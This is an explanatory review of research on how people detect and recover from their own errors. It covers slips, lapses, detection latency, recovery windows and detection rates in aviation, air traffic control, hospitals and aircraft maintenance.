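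Other people are also well placed to find mistakes, because they may not share the wrong belief. Blavier and colleagues cite experiments by Doireau and colleagues (1997) in which observers detected an operator's mistakes more easily than the operator's slips, the reverse of the usual order. For example, a knowledgeable colleague who hears that the engineer is about to delete the live database will object immediately. But if the engineer types a sensible-looking command in the wrong window, the colleague may not know that she meant to type it in the other one.

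### Omissions and forgotten intentions

An omission is hard to notice because it leaves no result to look at. Norman writes that if people forget both an action and the intention to do it, there is little to signal the error to them or to an onlooker. For example, an engineer who forgets to make a backup sees the same screen she would see if she had made one, so she discovers the omission only when she needs the backup.

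When people are unsure whether they have done something, they tend to look for its result. Blavier and colleagues give the example of checking coffee for sugar instead of trying to remember adding it. This works only if the action leaves a trace. Reason's example in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* is someone in the shower who can't remember whether they have shampooed their hair, when any evidence has already gone down the drain.

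People may also feel sure they remember doing something they only thought about, which Norman mentions as a kind of slip. Koriat and colleagues, whose work Blavier and colleagues review, suggested that people should be more likely to leave out an act if they have planned it in detail, presumably because a detailed plan is easy to confuse with a memory. If that is right, an engineer who carefully rehearses a backup in her head is more likely to believe she has made it.

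People find their lapses by remembering what they had intended to do, which is why Sellen treated lapses as fundamentally different from slips. Her participants remembered when something around them reminded them of the intention, when one thought led to another, when they felt that a goal was still unsatisfied, or when they went through what they had done and found a gap. Researchers call memory for things people mean to do later **prospective memory**.

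People sometimes remember only part of a forgotten intention. Reason describes an uneasy feeling that one should be doing something, without any idea of what, where or when. A person in this state has partly detected a lapse but can't correct it. In milder cases, people remember to walk to the refrigerator but not what they wanted from it.

Sellen and other colleagues studied these returning intentions directly in 1996. In the experiment, as Blavier and colleagues describe it, participants had a week of tasks to remember, some due at a certain time and some tied to an event. They wore electronic badges to signal whenever a task came to mind. Their surroundings prompted these thoughts more often than the thoughts came unprompted. Participants thought about a task less often after the opportunity to do it than before.

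The participants were also less likely to think of a task around the time they failed to do it than around the time they succeeded. This suggests that if an intention doesn't come to mind when it is needed, it is also less likely to do so soon afterwards, when the person could still notice the omission and make up for it. The study cannot show whether the cause is memory or motivation, since people may think less about tasks they don't care about.

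The psychologist Kurt Lewin held that an unfinished task can also stay in mind by itself. Work from 1927 by Bluma Zeigarnik, which Blavier and colleagues cite, adds that this depends on whether the person feels that the task is finished, whatever its actual state. An engineer who has deleted the old database, seen the command succeed and closed the ticket feels that she is done, so the task doesn't stay in her mind, even though she never made the backup.

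People often forget to carry out their intentions in ordinary office work. Eldridge and colleagues asked staff at two research institutions in Cambridge to write down their memory problems for about six weeks, and collected 182, of which 53 were forgotten intentions. One person forgot for a week to phone a doctor, finally remembered, found the number engaged, and forgot to try again. Among the problems the researchers classed as action slips, one person wrote a letter promising to enclose a programme and sealed the envelope without it. Another left the building while someone held the door open, and noticed the next morning that the switch by their name was still set to "IN".

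The researchers then sent a questionnaire to about 400 people at the company Rank Xerox, and 118 replied. On average, they said that slightly less than once a month they planned something and completely forgot about it until later. They reported a similar frequency for forgetting what they had been doing before an interruption, although 13 said this happened every day. When asked to pick the three most troublesome of 21 memory problems, 37 people included forgotten plans, and only forgetting items on a mental list and losing paper documents got more votes. The ratings of frequency and severity were almost perfectly correlated, so people may not have distinguished between how often a problem occurred and how much it bothered them.

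Routine checks can catch some lapses, because a person can follow a checklist without remembering what they intended to do. Of the 36 lapses for which Alexander could identify how the flight crew noticed the error, 17 (47%) were found during a routine check, compared with 32% for mistakes. The numbers are small, and she found no significant difference between the types of error. A check helps only if it includes the missing step and the person remembers to do the check.

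The questionnaire probably understates how often people forget what they meant to do. Respondents reported how often they forgot a plan "until later", so they could count only the plans they eventually remembered. If the engineer never thinks of the backup again and never needs it, she will report no lapse, and nobody else will have a reason to record one.

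## How quickly errors are noticed and how long they can still be undone

Whether people catch an error before it causes harm depends on the **detection latency**, the time from making the error to noticing it, and the **recovery window**, the time during which they can still stop or undo its effect. People notice some errors within a fraction of a second and others only hours after finishing the job. An engineer who forgets to back up a database can still do it that evening if nobody has touched the data, but if she accidentally deletes a live table, noticing a few seconds later may be too late.

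### Errors stopped before the key goes down

The fastest corrections happen within a single movement, in the "error sketches" that Blavier and colleagues describe, which most researchers now call **partial errors**. In a typical experiment, participants press one button with the left thumb for a red light and another with the right thumb for a green light. Electrodes detect any weak tensing of the wrong thumb before the correct one responds.

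Partial errors are wrong responses that people start but stop in time, so by definition all of them are corrected. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) describes a more useful measure, which is the number of partial errors divided by the total number of partial and actual errors. In one experiment it reviews, people stopped 93% of their wrong responses when they aimed for accuracy but only 71% when they aimed for speed, so the share they failed to stop was about four times as large when they aimed for speed.

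This measure also shows that a high error rate doesn't have to mean poor correction. Children aged 8 or 12 made errors on 9.7% of trials and young adults on 3.5%, yet both groups stopped about three quarters of their wrong responses. The children made more errors because they started more wrong responses. Patients with Parkinson's disease made more errors when taking dopamine medication, but Vidal and colleagues report that this whole increase came from stopping fewer wrong responses.

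People often don't notice that they have stopped an error. In *Detecting and correcting partial errors*, Rochet, Spieser and colleagues (2013) gave 18 students a task of this kind and asked them after every trial how sure they were, from 1 to 6, that they had made a partial error. Excluding trials where they were uncertain, the students' answers identified only about a third of their partial errors. They reported a partial error on just 1.6% of the trials without one. These students knew what a partial error was and were looking for it, so people doing ordinary work probably notice even fewer.

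The students were more likely to notice a partial error when the wrong muscle tensed strongly and when the correction came late. The correct muscle became active an average of 127 milliseconds after the wrong one when they missed the error, and 146 milliseconds when they noticed it. Rochet and colleagues suggest that awareness takes time to build up and that a quick correction interrupts this, which would make people least likely to notice the errors they correct fastest.

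Recordings of the brain's electrical activity also suggest that correcting an error and knowing about it are separate. Two responses matter here:

- The **error-related negativity** is a negative voltage that begins about 35 milliseconds after the wrong muscle tenses, before the button goes down. *Error*, a 2013 chapter from Sandia National Laboratories, gives its peak as about 80 milliseconds after the movement starts.
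- The **error positivity** is a positive voltage that comes later. It is generally absent when people make an error without realising it.

The negativity follows even errors that people never report, and a smaller version follows correct responses, so it can't be taken as the moment at which a person notices an error. It shows that brain activity differs between right and wrong responses before the button goes down, but not that the person knows which one they are making. It also doesn't depend on feeling the movement, since a patient who had lost the sensory nerve fibres that carry this feedback still produced a large negativity. This suggests that the brain can predict the effect of a movement from the command to make it. However, the negativity may not be completely independent of awareness. Vidal and colleagues mention errors of perception as a possible exception.

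The positivity is a better sign of awareness than the negativity. Partial errors produce a negativity but no positivity, which fits the finding that people notice only a third of them. The lack of any positivity is still a little surprising, but researchers average these recordings over many trials, so the unnoticed majority may hide a small effect from the noticed errors.

This early correction would not help an engineer who types a delete command in the wrong window. She presses the keys she meant to press, so there is no mistaken movement to stop.

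### Corrections within a second

People also correct errors quickly after pressing the wrong button. According to Rochet and colleagues, work that the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt began in the 1960s established that people can correct more than 95% of their errors in these tasks without a signal from the screen. In a later experiment that Vidal and colleagues cite, people pressed the correct button an average of 179 milliseconds after the wrong one, while ordinary correct responses to the light took 382 milliseconds. A thumb muscle must become active at least 70 milliseconds before the button goes down, so these corrections were already under way about 110 milliseconds after the error.

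The conference abstract *What make us aware of our (partial) errors?* reports that people consciously detect more than 90% of these errors. But such high rates apply to a very simple kind of slip. The participants know the rule, the right answer is obvious as soon as they think about it, and there are only two buttons, so anyone who realises they pressed the wrong one also knows how to correct it. An engineer who realises that she has deleted the wrong table still has to work out how to get it back.

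She may also be more likely to make another error if she reacts at once. People respond more slowly after an error, and Vidal and colleagues explain this by two effects. At first the error distracts people, which makes them slower and less accurate. If they have longer before the next response, they become more cautious, which makes them slower but more accurate. These experiments involve delays of seconds at most, so they may not apply to someone typing a recovery command. If they do, it would be sensible to pause briefly before repairing the damage, unless it is still spreading.

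Typing is closer to real computer work than pressing one of two buttons. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) collected nearly 15,000 errors from 145 people who typed single words they heard, and found evidence that people corrected some errors without being aware of it. A study that relied on typists' own reports would therefore miss some corrections, as well as most partial errors.

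In a 2010 study by the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump, a computer sometimes displayed an error that a skilled typist hadn't made, and sometimes corrected one that the typist had. The typists slowed down after their real errors but not after the false ones. But when they reported what had happened, they tended to go by the screen, taking the blame for errors the computer had inserted and the credit for those it had corrected. So if a screen shows the wrong thing, a person may slow down after making an error and still deny having made it.

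Speakers also interrupt themselves to repair errors. The psychologist Willem Levelt proposed that they monitor both their inner speech, before they say it, and the words they say aloud. This would explain why people sometimes break off after the first sound of a wrong word. They can't take that sound back, but they can often prevent its consequences. If a passenger says "left, no, right", the driver has heard the error but can still turn the correct way until the car reaches the junction.

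Typed commands usually have a similar grace period. A wrong letter does nothing until the engineer presses Enter, so she can correct it even if she takes several seconds to notice. After that, the same delay may be far too long. In the 2017 GitLab deletion, an engineer noticed within a second or two that he was deleting the wrong data, but most of it was already gone.

### Realising after the job is finished

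People notice some errors only after they have moved on to something else. Justin Saward, an engineer officer in the Royal Navy, had seen colleagues suddenly remember that they had left a tool in an engine bay or failed to replace an oil filler cap. Saward (2017), in *Individual Latent Error Detection (I-LED) in UK Naval Aircraft Maintenance*, studied these realisations in three ways. He left out errors found by inspectors or formal checks, so the results cover only errors that engineers noticed themselves.

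In the first study, 48 engineers each described one recent error of this kind in a questionnaire completed during group interviews. For the second, Saward gave diaries to 173 engineers in six helicopter squadrons and asked them to record such errors for two months. Only 64 returned their diaries, and 24 of those were blank. The other 40 contained 51 usable errors.

| | Interviews | Diaries |
|---|---|---|
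| Errors described | 48 | 51 |
| Lapses | 69% | 90% |
| Mistakes | 27% | 6% |
| Slips | 4% | 4% |
| Average delay before noticing | 201 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Noticed within two hours | about 70% | 78% |
| Noticed at work | 63% | 80% |

In both studies, most of these errors were lapses. Engineers probably notice most slips at once, as when they drop a tool, so few are left to come to mind later. The diaries are the better guide to delays because the engineers recorded each error soon after noticing it. In the interviews, they chose an example from the past year, and an error remembered at home in the evening may make a better story than one remembered ten minutes later.

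Engineers noticed 34 of the 51 errors in the diaries without deliberately going over their work. Objects and documents often seemed to prompt the realisation. One engineer went to return some tools, saw a spanner and realised that the bolts were still loose. Another was watching television at home and realised an error when a helicopter appeared on the news. In 30 cases the engineer was alone, usually doing something that took little concentration, such as walking, showering or a simple maintenance task.

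Engineers noticed their errors almost three times as quickly when they reviewed their work on purpose. This doesn't prove that reviewing speeds up detection, because people may be more likely to review a job they have just finished, and any error they find that way will be recent.

Saward concluded that the first two hours are a "golden" window for noticing errors, especially if the engineer stays in the same surroundings. But the effects of time and place are hard to separate, because the engineers spent most of those two hours at work, among tools and paperwork that could remind them of the error. In the diaries, engineers who noticed an error in the hangar did so after an average of 24 minutes, while those who noticed at home or in the mess took about four and a half hours. Going home may make people slower to remember, but errors noticed at home are also bound to be older, because people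 must finish work and travel there first.

These realisations were fairly reliable. The engineers checked every time an error came to mind and found a real one in 47 of 51 cases. Needless worry is still common over a longer period. In interviews, 33 of 44 engineers said they had at some point gone back to a job and found nothing wrong.

Like Sellen's diaries, these two studies cannot give a detection rate. The third study comes closer because instructors counted the errors. At a Royal Navy training school, they watched 60 junior engineers and 60 supervisors carry out five routine tasks each, and recorded errors that were still unnoticed when the task ended. Among participants who then received no help, the junior engineers noticed 11 of 33 errors (33%) and the supervisors noticed 3 of 53 (6%). The thesis gives the supervisors' figure as six in one place, but its percentage matches three.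 The supervisors' tasks were more complex, which may explain some of the difference. Together, these two groups noticed 14 of 86 errors (16%).

This figure is far below the 69% and 86% from the main laboratory studies, largely because it excludes every error the engineers noticed while working. If people noticed 80% of their errors during a job and 16% of the remainder afterwards, they would notice about 83% in total. Noticing errors after the job therefore adds little to the overall rate, but it may be the last chance to catch an error missed during the job before an inspection or a flight.

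Other groups received a prompt within two hours of finishing. The most successful prompt was "stop, look and listen", in which engineers paused, looked around and went over the job in their minds. With it, the junior engineers noticed 16 of 22 errors (73%) and the supervisors 21 of 29 (72%). Cards showing words or pictures of things engineers often forget gave less consistent results, and supervisors who saw the pictures noticed only 1 of 33 errors.

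The improvement from 6% to 72% is large, but its true size is uncertain because each group had only 12 people and each prompt went to a different training course. The supervisors who received word cards made 103 errors and those who used "stop, look and listen" made 29, even though both courses did the same five tasks and received their prompts only afterwards. Either the courses differed considerably to begin with or their instructors counted errors differently. Either difference could also have affected how many errors the engineers seemed to notice.

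### When noticing is soon enough

On 3 August 1985, a traffic controller at Assier station in France sent a train onto a single-track line while a late train was approaching from the other direction. He realised his error almost immediately, while the collision was still avoidable, but he had no way to contact the driver. The trains collided and 35 people died. A radio, which controllers later had, would have let him stop the train. Vidal and colleagues use the accident to show that detecting an error isn't enough if the operator has no means of correcting it.

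To catch an error before harm, a person has to notice it, have enough time left to correct it, and succeed in correcting it. The catch rate before harm is therefore a product of three factors:

**Catch rate before harm = D × P(L + C < W) × S**

- **D** is the self-detection rate.
- **P(L + C < W)** is the chance, for an error the person notices, that the detection latency (L) plus the time needed to correct it (C) is shorter than the recovery window (W).
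- **S** is the chance that the correction works, for an error the person notices with enough time to correct it.

The second and third factors must cover only the errors that remain after the previous step. Averages over all errors could give the wrong answer, because the errors people notice fastest, such as typing slips, are often the easiest to correct. An error that can never do harm has an unlimited recovery window.

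Suppose an engineer notices 80% of her errors, and 90% of her corrections work if she has time to make them. The errors she notices fall into four groups. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

| Share of noticed errors | Time to notice | Time to correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 40% | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 30% | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
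| 20% | 3 hours | 15 minutes | 3 hours 15 minutes |

If errors can be undone for one second, she has time to correct only the first group. With one minute she can also correct the second group, and with one hour the third.

| Recovery window | Noticed errors she has time to correct | Calculation | Catch rate before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10% | 80% × 10% × 90% | 7% |
| One minute | 50% | 80% × 50% × 90% | 36% |
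| One hour | 80% | 80% × 80% × 90% | 58% |

The engineer is equally attentive in all three cases and detects 80% of her own errors in each. Her catch rate before harm is eight times as high with an hour as with a second because she has longer to act. Even with unlimited time, it would not exceed 72%, because she never notices 20% of her errors and fails to repair another 8%.

The time needed to correct an error can matter as much as the time needed to notice it. If the window were ten seconds, the operator would notice half of her detected errors, or 40% of all her errors, before it closed. But her catch rate would still be 7%, because an error in the second group takes her five seconds to notice and another ten to correct. A quicker way to cancel the command would help her more than a quicker warning. If she could cancel in four seconds, she would finish after nine seconds, and her catch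 rate would rise to 36%.

Noticing more errors helps little when there is very little time to undo them. If the operator had one second to undo each error, noticing every error, but no faster than before, would raise the share she catches in time from only 7% to 9%. If she still noticed 80% of her errors but had a minute to undo each one, she would catch 36% in time. A database could provide that minute by hiding a deleted table immediately but waiting before it erases the data.

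Average delays are a poor substitute for the full distribution. In Saward's diaries, the average delay was two hours but the median was only 30 minutes, because a few engineers took much longer, up to 17 hours. If an error could be undone for one hour, at least half of the engineers would have noticed in time, but the average would suggest that they usually notice too late. The average delay in his interviews was 201 minutes, but it would have been more than eight hours if he had included one error that took nine days to come to mind.

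No kind of work yet has published figures for every term in the formula. The laboratory studies report only self-detection rates. Saward's diaries recorded how long aircraft engineers took to notice errors, but not how long they needed to correct them or how often they succeeded. Multiplying a detection rate from students by a delay from these engineers would give a precise number that doesn't apply to either group.

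## Detection rates in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals

In the two main laboratory studies, people noticed 69% and 86% of their errors. Most figures from hazardous work are much lower. Trainee air traffic controllers in one simulator noticed about a third of their errors, and a group of nurses noticed none. The gap exists partly because real work is harder, and partly because the rate depends heavily on who counts the errors. An instructor reviewing a simulator recording will count a wrong word that a controller corrected immediately. A pilot writing an incident report won't mention such a slip, but will describe flying through his assigned altitude and not noticing until a controller called him.

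In *Error and Threat Detection*, Frederick-Recascino and Gosiewski (2004) reviewed the literature for aviation and concluded that little was known about how individuals detect errors. The studies below are few, and several are old.

### Simulators and control rooms

Experts can review a simulator session afterwards and decide which actions were wrong, so errors that nobody noticed at the time are still counted. Woods's 1984 study used simulated emergencies at a nuclear power plant. According to Bove (2002), in *Development and Validation of a Human Error Management Taxonomy*, the operators noticed none of their own errors of diagnosis, and only people new to the situation found any. Bove's summary doesn't give the number of these errors, which matters because noticing none out of five would not be strong evidence.

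Bagnara and Rizzo (1989) studied production planning for a steelworks' automated hot strip mill, which rolls hot steel into long sheets. Much as in the laboratory studies, people noticed slips through sudden recognition and knowledge-based mistakes through strange results. But routine checks, which found almost no errors in Allwood's statistics problems, were useful in the steelworks simulations, particularly for slips. Bagnara's group also seems to have supplied the missing data behind the laboratory averages credited to Reason. Alexander writes that Reason calculated the 86% detection rate for skill-based errors from Allwood's study, the database experiment and a 1987 study by Bagnara and colleagues.

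Bove's own simulator study is more useful because it has a full set of counts. He analysed ten sessions with trainee controllers near the end of their basic training. Each team had a radar controller, who handled the aircraft from moment to moment, and a planner, who worked further ahead. An instructor sat behind them, and staff played the pilots. Two instructors later reviewed the helmet-camera and radio recordings with Bove, adding some errors to his list and removing others. The final list had 250 errors.

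For 243 of these errors, Bove could establish who, if anyone, noticed first. The person who made the error noticed first in 85 cases (35%) and somebody else in 104 (43%). Nobody noticed the other 54 (22%) during the session. The next table covers the two controllers' errors for which he could also determine the type.

| Type of error | Errors | Maker noticed first | Someone else noticed first | Nobody noticed |
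|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying or doing something other than intended | 43 | 34 (79%) | 8 | 1 |
| Forgetting something from the current shift | 32 | 12 (38%) | 17 | 3 |
| Mishearing or misreading | 27 | 9 (33%) | 17 | 1 |
| Poor decision or judgement | 37 | 5 (14%) | 21 | 11 |
| Failing to recall something learned in training | 63 | 3 (5%) | 27 | 33 |
| All | 202 | 63 (31%) | 90 | 49 |

The 79% in the top row is close to the laboratory rates for slips, which makes sense because most of these errors were slips of the tongue and the speaker knew the right word. The controllers noticed only 14% of their poor decisions, whereas laboratory participants noticed at least half of their rule-based mistakes.

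The overall rate of 31% depends on the trainees' inexperience. Nearly a third of their errors came from failing to recall a procedure or a standard phrase, and they had little chance of noticing those. The trainees' self-detection rate would be 43% without these errors. When Bove later interviewed experienced controllers about critical incidents, only 10 of the 158 errors he could classify were of this kind.

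Bove credited each error to whoever noticed it first, so a trainee who was about to correct a wrong flight level lost the credit if the instructor spoke a second earlier. A self-detection rate measured in a team therefore depends partly on how quickly the other members respond. If the trainees and pilots had been alone, they might have found some of the 104 errors that other people pointed out. If they had found all of them, their rate would have been 78%. Assuming that the errors nobody noticed would have stayed unnoticed, the true rate for people working unaided is between 35% and 78%.

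The trainee controllers may also have noticed some errors without saying so. Bove neither asked them to think aloud nor interviewed them afterwards, so if a trainee noticed a minor error and let it go without comment, Bove would probably have recorded it as undetected.

These counts can't be used to calculate how often people caught errors before harm. Bove found that 216 of 248 errors (87%) ended without consequences, but he put errors that somebody repaired in the same category as errors that would never have mattered. The people who made the errors also corrected more of them (93) than they were the first to notice, because they fixed some only after somebody else had pointed them out.

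### Fixation on a wrong diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis affects what an operator looks at next. Suppose a crew decides that a pump has failed. They check the readings around the pump, and each one that fits makes them more confident, even though several would look the same if a valve had stuck. When one reading doesn't fit, they suspect the gauge. Researchers call this a **fixation error**, in which a person is unwilling or unable to revise an interpretation even though the data suggest another one.

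Van Eekhout (1981) tested 36 marine engineer officers in a simulator of a supertanker's engine control room. They made 86 errors, about a quarter of which were wrong identifications of the fault. Another 13% came from settling on a possible cause before looking at the whole state of the system. According to Alexander, the officers tended to carry on with a task once they had some confirming evidence, without looking for evidence against their view.

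A newcomer hasn't acted on the diagnosis, so she has nothing to defend. She also has to work out the plant's state for herself from the current readings, including those the crew stopped checking an hour ago. These advantages presumably shrink if the crew begin by telling her that the pump has failed, because she then starts from their conclusion.

In 1982, Cooper and colleagues examined critical incidents in which one anaesthetist relieved another during an operation. They found that relief did good more often than harm, mainly because the relieving anaesthetist discovered an error or its cause. Handing over a patient is still risky, since the newcomer needs time to understand the case and the first anaesthetist may forget to pass something on. One of the Swedish incidents in Bove's thesis is similar. A controller missed a conflict between two aircraft although he had the paper strips for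 both in front of him. The colleague who came to relieve him saw it, but by then the aircraft were already too close together.

Operators may not correct an error immediately even when a colleague points it out. In a British case from 1996, an airliner was flying at 28,000 feet when a controller told the pilot to "maintain" 31,000. She didn't notice when he replied that he was climbing to 31,000, and he climbed towards another airliner at that height. Her support controller saw the climb on the radar and told her, but she replied that the aircraft wasn't on her frequency, although she had just spoken to the pilot and ticked his flight on her strip. The support controller and the chief controller had to try several times before she called the aircraft and turned it away.

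Sasou and Reason (1999), whose scheme Bove reviews, divide such team breakdowns into failures to detect an error, to tell the person who made it, and to get it corrected. The support controller detected the error and said so at once, but persuading the radar controller took time. Only she was talking to the pilots, so the airliners kept converging until she believed him.

### What colleagues notice

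Colleagues have a harder time noticing errors than newcomers would, because most of them have been present all along. In Bove's simulator, the fellow trainee was the first to notice 41 (26%) of the 158 errors that the person who made them didn't notice first. In the Swedish incidents that Bove analysed, colleagues noticed 15 of 56 (27%). Both samples are small and may agree by chance, but neither supports the idea that a second person will find most of the errors the first one misses.

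Which errors a colleague finds seems to depend on what the colleague knows. The bottom two rows of the table contain 100 errors, all poor decisions or failures to recall something from training. The fellow trainee was first to notice 6 of these and the instructor 40. Of the 59 errors of perception and short-term memory, the fellow trainee was first to notice 20 and the instructor 13. A trainee can easily hear that his partner has misheard a flight level, but he won't notice that she has left out a procedure if he has forgotten it too.

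Wioland and Doireau (1995) showed pilots and instructors a film of a routine commuter flight in which actors made planned errors. The viewers detected only a small share of the errors, mostly mistakes and few slips. Doireau and colleagues reported the same pattern in 1997. Bove suggests that outside observers analyse the situation at a fairly high level and don't know what the operator intended. In contrast, when Mogford and colleagues (1997) showed instructors five recordings of air traffic sequences that contained operational errors, the instructors identified the error in nearly every case. These instructors were specialists in the job they were watching, but comparing the two studies isn't a fair test of expertise, because the instructors had only serious errors to find and Bove counts an error as found if any of the four observers spotted it.

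Talking about a plan lets others find its flaws before anyone carries it out. In Bove's simulator, people noticed 16 of 28 poor decisions at the planning stage, usually through conversation. But they noticed all of the slips only as the controller was making them, and most of the forgotten items only from their consequences.

Across Bove's three studies of actual errors, pilots noticed 18 of the controllers' errors and other controllers noticed 72, excluding instructors. A pilot hears the radio but sees little of the surrounding traffic. Wioland and Amalberti (1998) proposed that the chance of finding someone else's error depends on how much of the situation and the goals the two people share. The controllers' results fit this, although sharing too much can also hinder detection, as it did for the two trainees with the same gaps in their knowledge.

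### Observers on wards and in cockpits

In 1962, Barker published a study of nine hospital nurses giving medication. An observer recorded 93 errors, and according to Alexander, the nurses noticed none of them. The most common error, at 37%, was failing to give a dose before the next one was due. In another 18%, the nurse gave a patient a drug that nobody had ordered for them.

A result of zero is surprising for trained people doing familiar work, but Barker's definition of an error partly explains it. He counted a dose as wrong only once the patient had received it, or had gone without it for long enough. A nurse who picked up the wrong bottle, read the label and put it back had made no error by this standard. Barker's observer therefore counted only the mistakes that nurses had not already corrected. Saward's count of aircraft maintenance errors also began at the end of the task, and engineers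 who were not prompted noticed only 16% of them.

The nurses on the ward also had little chance of noticing an error later. They worked from medication cards, which nobody rechecked against the physicians' original orders, so a nurse who exactly followed a card that was wrong would see no discrepancy. When a patient reacted badly, staff attributed it to the illness or to a reaction to the drug. A late or missing dose usually leaves no visible sign.

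The zero itself is somewhat doubtful. Alexander says the nurses didn't report their errors because they hadn't noticed them, but doesn't explain how Barker distinguished a nurse who hadn't noticed from one who had noticed and kept quiet. Nine nurses is also a very small sample, and hospitals have changed a great deal since 1962. The result shows that a self-detection rate can be close to zero in a particular kind of work, but it isn't a reliable guide to the rate for nurses today.

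Barker's extrapolation to a full year has held up better, because it compares two ways of counting errors. The observed errors implied about 51,000 a year, while staff had filed 36 reports, or one for every 1,400 errors. So few reports may mean that people catch their errors at once or that they never find out about them, and the reports can't show which. Alexander cites the gap as evidence that people correct most errors too quickly for them to be reported, but Barker's nurses corrected none of theirs.

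*Error Management Training*, an Australian study (Thomas and Petrilli, 2004), cites audits by observers on ordinary airline flights, in which crews made an average of one to five errors per flight and failed to detect up to half of them. Crews therefore noticed at least half of their errors, a much higher share than the nurses or the trainee controllers did. That share includes errors that one pilot made and the other pointed out, so the share that pilots noticed themselves must be lower.

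Some of these "errors" may have been deliberate. When Klinect and colleagues observed airline crews in 1999, the most frequent category of error was intentional non-compliance, such as skipping a required step. If the later audits used the same categories, observers could easily have recorded a violation as an undetected error because the crew did not react to it. Leaving the violations out might raise the crews' detection rate.

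Crews may also notice an error and decide that it isn't worth fixing. Klinect and colleagues found that about 85% of crew errors had no consequences. In Wioland and Amalberti's air traffic control simulation, participants tolerated more harmless errors as they gained experience. Their earlier work (1996) explains this as a compromise between keeping control of the situation and saving mental effort. Orasanu and colleagues (1999) found that captains and first officers in a flight simulator missed more errors when the risk was low. If observers can't tell ignored errors from missed ones, the detection rates they report will be too low, mostly for the errors that matter least.

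Thomas and Petrilli interviewed 14 experienced instructors and training captains about how they manage errors. The pilots said they keep a mental picture of the flight and watch for anything that diverges from it, cross-check each other, and expect errors to happen. They also said they rely on feeling uncomfortable before they know what is wrong, much like Allwood's participants when a result looked strange. Interviews can't measure how often these methods work.

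### Incident reports

The figure that pilots notice about a quarter of their own errors comes from Alexander's thesis. She used the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American database where pilots report things that went wrong. She found 1,091 reports that fitted her criteria, all from commercial passenger flights. She could use 245 of them, and in 224 of those she could tell who had noticed the error. The person who made the error noticed it in 54 cases (24%), the other crew member in 42 (19%), air traffic control in 118 (53%) and ground staff in 10.

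Incident reports, like diaries, leave out errors that nobody noticed and most of those that people corrected within seconds, so the 24% isn't a self-detection rate. Pilots also have a strong reason to report an error that a controller saw, because a pilot who files within ten days can avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. Alexander points out that the database therefore has too few errors that pilots caught early and too many that controllers caught late.

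The distortion can be large. Suppose pilots make 1,000 slips while setting altitudes and correct 940 of them immediately. Only the other 60 lead to reports. Controllers notice 36 of these, the other pilot notices 15 and the pilot who made the slip notices 9. Anyone working from the database would conclude that pilots notice 15% of their own slips, when they actually notice 94.9%. In Alexander's sample, the figure was 14% for slips and 26% for lapses. This reverses the usual order, as one would expect if pilots catch most slips too early to report them.

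Bove's two sets of data are good evidence that incident reports tend to leave out errors caught early, because he classified both sets the same way. In the simulator, trainees noticed 142 of 192 detected errors (74%) before the errors had any outcome. In the Swedish incident reports, the figure was 5 out of 46 (11%). Qualified controllers are surely no worse than trainees at catching errors early, but the errors they catch early don't lead to incidents, or investigators don't think they are worth recording.

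*Altitude deviations*, an analysis of ten pilot reports, describes the cockpit as an error-tolerant system, in which the pilots and the automatic equipment can detect and correct errors that arise there. On this view, each incident report records a breakdown of that system. Such reports help explain what went wrong, but they contain almost no information about how often the system worked.

Controllers would account for many detections even in an unbiased sample, because they issue the clearances that pilots follow. A pilot who misunderstands a clearance and flies what he thinks he heard sees nothing wrong, but the controller knows the actual clearance and can see the aircraft on radar. In an earlier study of 371 altitude deviations from the same database, Degani and colleagues (1991) found that controllers had noticed 180, or 49%. Crews noticed more of the deviations on highly automated aircraft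 (about 100 of 186) than on conventional ones (about 70 of 185), perhaps because the automated aircraft display the target altitude in more places.

Alexander's text and tables also disagree. The text gives 54 self-detected errors out of 224, but her tables by type of error give 45 out of 218, or 21%, and her table by level of performance gives 46. Errors that she could not classify might account for the missing self-detected cases. They can't explain why the number of errors noticed by the other crew member rises from 42 in the text to 45 in the tables, which cover fewer errors overall. Readers who need an exact count can take it from the version that Sarter and Alexander published in 2000. For most purposes, "between a fifth and a quarter" is precise enough, because the bias in the sample is much larger than the discrepancy.

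Official investigations count errors differently from pilots' own reports. Bove studied 45 Swedish investigations from 1997 and 1998. The investigators had usually heard from the controllers involved and could compare their accounts with radar and voice recordings, so they could find errors that everybody had missed. Bove identified 144 controller errors and analysed the 80 for which he and a second rater independently agreed on who, if anyone, had noticed the error. The controller who made the error noticed it in 24 cases (30%), someone else noticed it in 22 (28%) and nobody noticed it in 34 (43%). No automatic warning system was the first to detect any of the 80.

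Bove counted an error as noticed only if there was still time to act on it. If a controller realised his mistake only after two aircraft had passed each other, Bove counted the error as unnoticed. His rate is therefore lower than an ordinary self-detection rate would be, but more relevant to preventing harm. It is also uncertain, because the calculation leaves out nearly half of the errors, on which the two raters disagreed.

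If Bove had left out the errors nobody noticed, as the pilots' database does, his figure for controllers would have been 24 out of 46, or 52%, more than double Alexander's 24%. Controllers may be better than pilots at noticing their own errors, but they also have nobody watching them the way they watch pilots.

### Why pilots found half of their knowledge-based errors

Alexander's most surprising result was that pilots had themselves noticed a larger share of their knowledge-based errors (12 of 24, or 50%) than of their skill-based errors (31 of 164, or 19%) or rule-based errors (3 of 29, or 10%). Control-room research had led her to expect knowledge-based errors to be the hardest to notice. In laboratory studies, too, people usually noticed a smaller share of their knowledge-based errors than of their slips.

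Alexander suggests that pilots reasoning about an unfamiliar situation know they are unsure, so they watch closely to see whether their solution works. A pilot applying a familiar rule feels no such doubt and doesn't check. This is plausible and would also explain the low figure for rule-based errors. It doesn't explain why nuclear operators, who also had to reason about unfamiliar emergencies, noticed none of their wrong diagnoses.

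The pilots' share of the knowledge-based errors may be higher simply because controllers noticed fewer of them. The sample includes only errors that somebody noticed, so when the controllers' share falls, the pilots' share rises automatically. Controllers noticed 59% of the skill-based and rule-based errors but only 25% of the knowledge-based ones, perhaps because they can see an aircraft at the wrong altitude but not a pilot's misunderstanding of the autopilot. Within the cockpit, where both pilots can see the same instruments, the pilot who made the error noticed 12 of the 17 knowledge-based errors that either pilot found (71%) and 31 of the 62 skill-based ones (50%). With samples this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

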